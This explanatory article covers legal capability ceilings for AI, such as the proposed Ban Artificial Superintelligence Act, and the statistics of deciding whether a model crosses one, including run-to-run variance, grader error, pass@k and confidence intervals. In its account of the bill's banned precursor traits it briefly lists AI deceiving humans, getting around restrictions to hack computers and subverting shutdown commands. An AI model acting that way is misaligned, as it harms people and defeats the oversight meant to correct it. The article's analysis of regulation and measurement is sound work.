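# Deciding whether an AI system exceeds a capability ceiling: measurement error, burden of proof and the cost of mistakes

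## What a capability ceiling asks a test to decide

A capability ceiling is a legal limit on the abilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A law with such a ceiling prohibits people from building or using any system above it, whatever their purpose and whether or not the system has harmed anyone. Inspectors enforce many technical limits by reading an instrument, such as a scale that weighs lorries, but no instrument measures an ability directly. Officials can only set the system tasks, count the ones it solves and infer from the count whether it exceeds the ceiling. They can wrongly conclude that a system exceeds the ceiling or that it doesn't.

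Interest in such ceilings has grown with concern about superintelligence, hypothetical AI that surpasses human reasoning. Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a call to ban its development at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Legislators have since put the idea into bills. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that private member's bills like this one very rarely become law. A more detailed proposal is before the United States Congress.

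### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI below that level, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

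The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, first applies the term to a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to show such capabilities. The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as introduced slightly differently: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The difference would matter to a tester, because a system that exactly equals human performance meets the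 summary's wording but not Stan's, and a "broad range" of tasks may be fewer than "most" of them.

The bill would also prohibit some systems that are not superintelligent. According to Del Schlangen, whose November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason criticises the bill, this prohibition applies to systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. Senator Bernie Sanders's office had earlier given subverting shutdown commands as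 another example of an ability the bill would ban, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

According to Reason's account of the provision, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one such trait, and deployment includes use inside the company. The prohibition therefore covers a model that has never left its developer's servers, and the question of whether it is prohibited can arise long before anyone thinks of selling it.

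Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Reason reports that the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness in criminal law means, roughly, consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so a developer whose own tests put a model close to the ceiling may have a legal problem before any official has looked at the model.

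Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the agency would monitor frontier systems (the most advanced ones) for dangerous capabilities throughout their existence, with independent scientific and technical advice from a board of experts. Firms would have to submit plans to the agency before development and obtain its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Sanders and Casar promise clear rules and a process for reviewing models, but their summary attaches no test, score or margin of error to either definition of superintelligence, and contains nothing on who must prove that a system meets one. A prosecution would bring in a second decision-maker, because the agency cannot send anyone to prison on its own finding. The same test result could come before an official considering an approval and, some months later, before a jury.

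The temporary pause, by contrast, has a numerical threshold. Stan reports that it applies to systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and that it would last until the department is fully staffed and has set its rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A developer can estimate the number of operations from the chips it used, their speed and the length of the training run. People could still dispute the estimate, but they would agree on what was being estimated. However, the number of operations measures only the computation used in training, and the permanent ban concerns what a system can do.

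The bill has not passed, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control, where even much less sweeping AI regulation has struggled. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred back to the September bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

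### From statutory words to a measurable quantity

Nobody can test whether a system can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" until someone specifies which humans to compare it with and under what conditions. An ordinary adult, a working lawyer and the best contract specialist in the country will perform very differently at drafting a contract, so one system could easily exceed the first and fall well short of the third. The conditions include whether the person has an hour or a month, whether the system has internet access, and whether it gets one attempt or fifty. Because of the words about easy modification, the tester must also consider what the system could do after some additional work. "Easily" would then need its own limit, perhaps in money or in hours of an engineer's time.

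Whether an AI system outperforms people in most domains depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a regulator divides cognitive work into ten domains, and a system outperforms people in six of them. If the regulator then decides that the other four are too coarse and splits each in two, the same system is ahead in six domains and people are ahead in eight, so it no longer outperforms them in most. A legislature can settle the matter by writing the list of domains into law or by letting a department write it. Until one of them does, two honest testers could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

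The precursor list is more specific, but it raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it leaves open how much faster research must go before a system "greatly" accelerates it. Reason cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Schlangen thinks people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly", which seems right. (Schlangen's larger complaint is that the list already describes models in use today.) If a statute said "doubles the rate of progress" instead, people would argue about how to measure the rate.

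An evaluator cannot test a system against the second definition by letting it try to disempower humanity. A lawyer raised a related difficulty in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, define the target as whatever could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a rule based on the final outcome cannot operate until the damage is done, and proposes prohibiting measurable precursors instead. Nuclear and missile controls do this with figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km. For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds for autonomous replication, for acquiring resources at scale and for systematic deception, purely as illustrations.

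The Act's six listed traits are precursors in this sense, although its general phrase "could lead to" comes close to the formula that the essay rejects. But the nuclear comparison overstates what a threshold for AI could achieve. Mass is a physical quantity, and 8 kg of plutonium is 8 kg in any laboratory. A system deceives on some occasions and not on others, so the threshold has to be a rate of deception on specified tasks under specified conditions. Putting a number in the law makes the threshold precise, but it does not make it easier to tell whether a particular system exceeds it.

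Sharp lines also encourage people to operate close to them. The lawyer's essay describes multinational companies that arrange their affairs right up to the boundary between tax avoidance and evasion, and can prove with audited books that they have stayed on the lawful side. If AI developers did the same, they would build systems just under the ceiling. Close cases, where measurement errors can change the verdict, would then be common.

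### A model that solves 84 tasks out of 100

Suppose that a legislature has defined a population of tasks, each of which a system either solves or fails, and fixed the conditions of testing. It sets the ceiling at a success rate of 80% and prohibits any system above it. An evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the population and gives them to a model, which tries each task once and solves 84. Each task in the test is an *item*, and the model's score is 84%.

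The legal limit applies to the model's *true success rate*, not to that score. The true success rate is the share of all tasks of the defined kind that the model would solve over unlimited testing. Since unlimited testing is impossible, the evaluator uses the score to estimate the rate, much as a pollster interviews a thousand voters to estimate the views of the electorate. The score may differ from the true rate even if the 84 solved tasks were counted correctly. A model with a true rate of 79% could solve 84 tasks if the test happened to draw tasks that suited it, and a model with a true rate of 88% could also solve 84 if the draw was less favorable.

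Two mistakes are therefore possible. If the true rate is 79% and the department finds that the model exceeds the ceiling, the finding is a *false positive*, and the developer may lose a lawful model and perhaps go out of business. If the true rate is 88% and the department makes no such finding, the result is a *false negative*, and a prohibited system stays in use. Both terms describe whether the department applied the ceiling correctly, not whether the legislature set it in the right place. A model at 79% might be dangerous in ways that the chosen tasks don't test, but a department that let it pass would still have applied the law correctly.

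The law also needs a *burden of proof*, a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An inconclusive test leaves the model lawful if the government bears the burden and prohibited if the developer does. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be to meet that burden. "More likely than not" is a low standard, and "beyond reasonable doubt", which criminal courts use, is a very high one. A legislature can set the burden and the standard independently, though people often confuse them. It could, for example, make the developer prove that a model is below the ceiling but require only that this be more likely than not, or it could leave the burden with the government and require near certainty.

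When a model solves 84 of 100 tasks and the ceiling is a true success rate of 80%, it matters a good deal who bears the burden of proof. A developer that had to show the true rate was 80% or less would start with a score that counts against it. If the government instead had to show the rate was above 80%, the score would support its case, but it would have to explain how strong the evidence from a four-task margin is. The score is above the ceiling, but it isn't enough by itself to establish that the true success rate is too, and so that the model is illegal.

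## Why the same system scores differently each time

If the evaluator gives the model the same 100 tasks again under the same settings, the model may solve 81 of them, or 86. This spread between repeated scores is the *run-to-run variance*, and it adds to the variation caused by chance in choosing the 100 tasks. Part of it comes from the model and the computers that run it. The test environment and the grader, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, can also change a score when the model has not changed.

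### Random choices and rounding errors

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

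In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

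Rounding causes the difference. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, and how many requests it is handling affects the order in which it adds. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet therefore gets a slightly different calculation depending on how busy the service is. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences hardly affect tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and matter most between 0.2 and 0.8.

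Differences in hardware and batch size can change scores substantially. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one model's accuracy on a short set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9 percentage points. On a set of 500 problems, it was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

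Engineers can remove this source of variance, but doing so slows computation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the server's load, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for serving models has begun to adopt the technique.

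A regulator could get the same score every time by requiring temperature 0 and identical arithmetic. But *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because it changes the system under test. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from one third on the hardest question to certainty on the easiest. At normal temperature it averages 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives the answer it considers more likely, so it gets a question right whenever its chance was above one half, and its average rises to 75%. If the legal ceiling were 70%, the model would exceed it only at temperature 0.

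### How agents drift apart

Most tests of advanced systems now involve agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. An early difference between two runs changes what the agent reads next, and therefore what it does afterwards.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real problem in open-source software and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The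 median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more consistent, and for one configuration the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer tasks at temperature 0, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature. It would therefore exceed a 25% ceiling at its recommended temperature but not at temperature 0.

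Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the record of an attempt. For DeepSWE-preview, the median divergence came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Two runs of another model at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens while considering a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, understood the program better and solved the task.

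Longer tasks leave more room for scores to vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office work that often takes over 100 steps. They point out that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues used open models that were well behind the best systems of late 2026, but newer measurements show the same kind of variation, though the amount differs widely. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, eight agents had standard deviations between 0.6 and 3.9 points over three rounds. The leader, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, so it would have been below a 35% ceiling in two rounds and above it in the third. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications that keep changing, reports a standard deviation of only 0.004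 for Anthropic's Fable 5, against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation, so it would be rash to conclude that the strongest models now score consistently.

How much scores vary also depends on the kind of task. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked on scientific problems for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), its gains from routine engineering were similar in every run. One problem depended on a less obvious idea, which the model found in two of four runs.

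A system's overall score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times through 32 test points (16 coding scenarios with two simulated users each). Its overall quality score barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. But it passed the formal checks in all five runs at only 15 points, failed every time at one, and had mixed results at the other 16. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, compared two runs of one model at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) found more consistent results on tasks with particle physics software, where 82.5% of model-task pairs had the same outcome in all five runs.

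### The test computer and the grader

An agent's score depends partly on the memory and processing power of the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model with six resource allowances on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that type commands. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than with the tightest one. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and any change in the score was within the noise. Beyond that, the model solved tasks it could not solve before, for instance by installing large software packages that had previously exhausted the memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

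Six points is more than the gap between the invented model's 84% and its ceiling. Repeating the test would not expose the problem, because allowing too little memory makes the score too low every time. A law that fixes "the conditions of testing" would have to fix memory and time limits as well. Anthropic's engineers also noticed, without measuring it, that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. A government department testing over the developer's public service usually can't reserve hardware for its tests, as the developer can.

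Tests also change as people repair them. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and scores rose most on tasks that agents had been failing because of faults such as unsuitable resource limits or wrong specifications. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 pairings of a model with an agent program on the old and new versions. Most scored higher on the new one, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a numbering rule that a regulator could copy. It separates changes to the tasks or the agent's resources, which require everyone to run the test again, from changes to the grader, which require only regrading the existing attempts.

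Grading also adds error. When a task has no simple right answer, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of attempts, with one attempt from each model in every pair. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge picked the attempt from its own family, and in 5% each picked the other's. Both judges still favored GPT-5.5 on average, so the choice of judge mattered mainly in close cases, which include deciding whether a model near a legal ceiling exceeds it.

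An automated test of computer code is usually more consistent, but it can make the same mistake every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. Some of the automated checks reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions don't mention, and others accept incomplete work. If faulty checks had rejected correct solutions to five of the 16 tasks that the invented model "failed", the model would actually have solved 89 tasks, and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

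### More runs or more tasks

If the grading is sound and the conditions stay the same, two kinds of chance remain. A model finds some tasks harder than others, so its score depends on which tasks the evaluator drew. It may also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST names the same two sources. Miller shows that their variances add up:

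Var(score) = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (n × K)

Here n is the number of items and K the number of runs. The between-item variance, σ_b², measures how much the model's chance of success varies between items. The within-item variance, σ_w², is the average variance of its results on a single item. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, which is how far the score typically falls from the true success rate by chance. Adding items reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second.

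Suppose the invented model's true success rate is exactly 84%. If each task ends in success or failure, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.134, however the variance is split between them. The score from one run of 100 tasks therefore has a standard error of √(0.134/100), or about 3.7 percentage points.

How much ten runs would help depends on the balance between within-item variance (σ_w²) and between-item variance (σ_b²), which two runs are enough to estimate roughly. If a model solves a task with probability p, two attempts give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-item variance for that task. The evaluator can therefore estimate σ_w² by counting the tasks whose result changed and dividing by twice the total number of tasks. If 12 tasks in 100 change, which is close to the rate in *WatchPoint*, σ_w² is about 0.06 and σ_b² about 0.074. The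 table compares that model with two extreme ones.

| How a model reaches 84% | Tasks in 100 that change between two runs (on average) | Standard error, 100 tasks once | Standard error, 100 tasks ten times | Standard error, 1,000 tasks once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 84% of tasks | 0 | 3.7 points | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Some tasks certain, others uncertain | 12 | 3.7 points | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
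| Has an 84% chance on every task | 27 | 3.7 points | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

For the model that always solves the same tasks, running each task nine more times adds no information. For the model with an equal chance on every task, the extra runs are as informative as 900 new tasks. For the mixed model they help somewhat, but even unlimited runs could not bring the standard error below 2.7 points, because the 100 tasks might be unusually easy or hard. With a fixed budget of 1,000 attempts, new tasks are never worse than repeats. Repeats make sense when no new tasks are available, or when writing a new task costs much more than rerunning an old one.

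Real agents mostly fall between the extremes. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) report the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. It is 1 for the first model in the table and 0 for the last. They ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where about 70% of the variance came from inconsistent results on the same question. GPT-5 reached 0.63 on those questions. The pass counts in *AgentLens* give a correlation of a little under 0.4.

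Pooling repeated runs can make a test look more precise than it is. Someone who runs 100 tasks ten times may treat the results as 1,000 independent attempts and report a standard error of 1.2 points. For the first model in the table, the correct figure is 3.7, because the last nine runs added no information. Miller warns against this pooling. Mustahsan and colleagues also warn against it and give the correct split, although they print the pooled formula earlier in their paper.

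The recommended number of runs also depends on the question being asked. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes about 36. These figures cover only the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that when two models take the same test, inconsistency between attempts usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, because an easy set of questions raises both scores and the effect mostly cancels out. The department cannot assume the same when it compares one model with a fixed legal ceiling, because the effect of the questions does not cancel out.

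Wang also describes a case where the between-item part drops out. If only a fixed set of questions matters, as in a driving theory test with a published list, there is no wider population to estimate. A legislature could define its ceiling this way, and evaluators could then measure a model's success rate very precisely with enough runs. But developers could train their models on the list, or train them to fail it.

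### One attempt, several attempts or every attempt

When a model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, researchers use three measures of its success rate. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. All three are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

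To estimate them, an evaluator runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and the evaluator averages each over all the tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in seven runs out of ten. Its pass@1 on that task is 70%. Any five of the ten runs must include a success, because only three failed, so pass@5 is 100%. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs, 21 contain only successes, which makes pass^5 about 8%.

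In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 with one of the scaffolds had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. A law with a ceiling of 70% would prohibit this system only if it used pass@5. With a ceiling of 55%, the law would prohibit it on pass@1 too. Some tests already report all three kinds of score. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets agents planning and scheduling problems, gives the mean pass rate, pass@3 and pass^3.

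The choice of metric can also separate two models with the same pass@1 score. A model that always solves the same 84% of tasks has a pass^5 of 84%, while one with an 84% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass^5 of 0.84^5, or 42%. If the law set an 80% ceiling on pass^5, the first model would exceed it and the second would fall well below it.

The right measure for a legislature depends on what it is worried about. If it fears that a system could break into a computer network, pass@k is suitable, because one success in 20 attempts may be all an attacker needs. This assumes that failed attempts do the attacker little harm and that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. If the legislature fears that a system could run a power station or a company without people, pass^k is more informative, because the system would have to succeed nearly every time. Researchers at Princeton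 University tested 14 leading models, with five runs per task, and found that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Systems would therefore probably reach a ceiling on pass^k later than one set at the same percentage on pass@1.

A law that uses pass@k must also specify k. A model with a 10% chance on every task has a pass@1 of 10%, far below the invented ceiling, but its pass@16 is 81%. Without a fixed k, a developer and a department could agree on the result of every attempt and still disagree about whether the model is prohibited. The invented law avoids this dispute by setting its ceiling on pass@1, the true success rate with one try per task. The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in the summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves it open, because the phrase could refer to a system's average attempt, its best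 attempt, or what it can do every time.

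## How few test items limit what a score can show

To get a more precise score for the invented model, an evaluator could give it 10,000 tasks instead of 100. This would take little effort if the tasks were easy. But a capability ceiling would probably apply to some of the hardest work that people do, and tests of such work are small because good tasks take a long time to write. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well agents use software tools, has 1,000 tasks, and experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing, checking and documenting each one. The full set took 4,600 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

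Most hard tests are much smaller. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several. CUAD, a test of reading contracts, has 510 documents and cost an estimated $2 million because law students labelled the documents and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels. More than 60 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions. Tests with thousands of questions mostly cover easier material, such as school science, on which many models already score close to the maximum.

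Hard tests are also expensive to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens on a single task, so evaluators sometimes have fewer than 20 results to work with. Adding tasks brings diminishing returns, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, and halving it takes four times as many.

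### The textbook interval and its faults

When each task ends in success or failure, a score p̂ on n independent tasks has a standard error of

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

and the textbook 95% *confidence interval* is

p̂ ± 1.96 × SE

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title). Under this theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. For a system that completes 84 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 76.8% to 91.2%. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true success rate, so the 95% describes the method rather than this particular range.

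With few tasks, the bell curve is a poor approximation. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed score, which may be some way off the model's true success rate. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. If it solves 17 of 20, the top of the interval is an impossible 100.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

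One study measured how often the textbook interval misses by simulating models whose true success rates were known. It drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. It then counted how often the intervals produced by several methods contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate in only 92.5% of tests, so it missed in 7.5% instead of the intended 5%. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the test's own results thousands of times, also missed too often.

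Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method came close to the stated coverage even in very small tests, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either. The Bayesian method had some advantage in the simulation because it starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely, and the simulation chose them that way. The Wilson interval makes no such assumption. When the researchers chose the rates differently, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the textbook interval.

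### Which success rates fit a score of 84

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is compatible with the score. A candidate rate is compatible if the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that a model with that rate would have. At a rate of 80%, the standard error on 100 tasks is 4 points. A score of 84% is one standard error away, which is unremarkable, so 80% belongs in the interval. Solving for the lowest and highest compatible rates gives

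(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the invented model, the result is 75.6% to 89.9%. The legal ceiling of 80% lies inside, so the test is compatible with a lawful model and also with a prohibited one.

The Bayesian method treats the true rate as something that has a probability distribution. Before the test, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After a model has solved s tasks out of n, the distribution becomes

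Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

The beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1, and the 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. For the invented model the curve is Beta(85, 17), and the interval again runs from about 76% to 90%. Statisticians call this a credible interval, and an official can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people wrongly think a confidence interval means the same thing. But that statement about the true rate depends on the starting assumption, and a developer's lawyers could dispute it.

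A court might prefer the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, though Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. For the invented model, this interval runs from about 75% to 91%, so the choice of interval makes little difference here.

The choice between the textbook and Wilson intervals matters more for a model right at the ceiling. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 80%, which is lawful. The textbook interval lies entirely above 80% if the model solves 87 or more of the 100 tasks, which has a 4.7% chance of happening. The Wilson interval does so only if the model solves 88 or more, which has a 2.5% chance, the correct figure for one side of a 95% interval. An official who used the textbook formula would therefore wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the ceiling almost twice as often as intended.

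The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger tests. No model can solve exactly 84% of 20 tasks, so the first row uses the nearest possible score.

| Tasks solved | Score | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Is 80% inside the Wilson interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 69.4% to 100.6% | 64.0% to 94.8% | Yes |
| 84 of 100 | 84% | 76.8% to 91.2% | 75.6% to 89.9% | Yes |
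| 840 of 1,000 | 84% | 81.7% to 86.3% | 81.6% to 86.1% | No |

A model that appears to be well above the ceiling on 20 tasks could really be at 65%, whereas 1,000 tasks make the interval narrow enough to exclude 80%. The real results of *MCP-Atlas* are about as precise as this 1,000-task example. One model scored 78.2% on the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, with a 95% interval of 2.5 points either side.

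A score of 84% rules out a true rate of 80% only if the test has about 385 tasks or more. At 4.6 hours each, writing them would take one expert about a year. The closer a model is to the ceiling, the more tasks the department needs to establish which side it is on. A score of 82%, which is half as far from the ceiling, would require about four times as many.

### Related tasks count for less

All these calculations treat the tasks as independent. But test authors often write several questions about one document, or take several tasks from one software project, and a model that does poorly on one of them is likely to do poorly on the others. Each additional task from the same source therefore adds less information than a task from a new source.

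If the tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is roughly as informative as one with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. Suppose the evaluator drew 20 software projects at random and took five tasks from each, and the correlation was 0.3. The 100 tasks would be worth about 45, and the Wilson interval for a score of 84% would widen to about 71% to 92%. With a correlation of 1, every group would succeed or fail as a whole, and the 100 tasks would be worth only 20.

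Miller, whose variance formula appears above, recommends correcting the standard error directly:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂))

Here yᵢ is 1 if the model solved task i and 0 if it failed. The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks from the same group. A pair adds to the total if the model solved both tasks or failed both, and subtracts from it if the model solved only one. In *evalci*, a software library for such calculations, Chandrahas (2026) cites Miller's finding that the corrected standard error can be more than three times the uncorrected one. With a threefold increase, 100 tasks would give only about as much precision as 11 independent tasks.

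Correcting for grouped questions doesn't make the interval from a small test reliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, both the corrected textbook interval and the ordinary Wilson interval missed the true value too often when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The invented evaluator avoids the problem by drawing each task separately from the whole population, but a real department could do that only if someone had compiled the population first.

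### The tasks in the test and all the tasks like them

An evaluator can also calculate a precise interval for the wrong quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's success rate on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its success rate on all potential questions similar to those.

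A model that always solves the same 84 of the 100 tasks has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 84%, but its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 76% to 90%. For a less consistent model, both are uncertain. If the results on 12 of the 100 tasks change between runs, as in the mixed case in the previous section, the standard error from one run is about 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.7 points for generalized accuracy.

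NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, gives results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly only in benchmark accuracy. The simple formula based on n gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy are wider than necessary because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is irrelevant when measuring accuracy on a fixed set.

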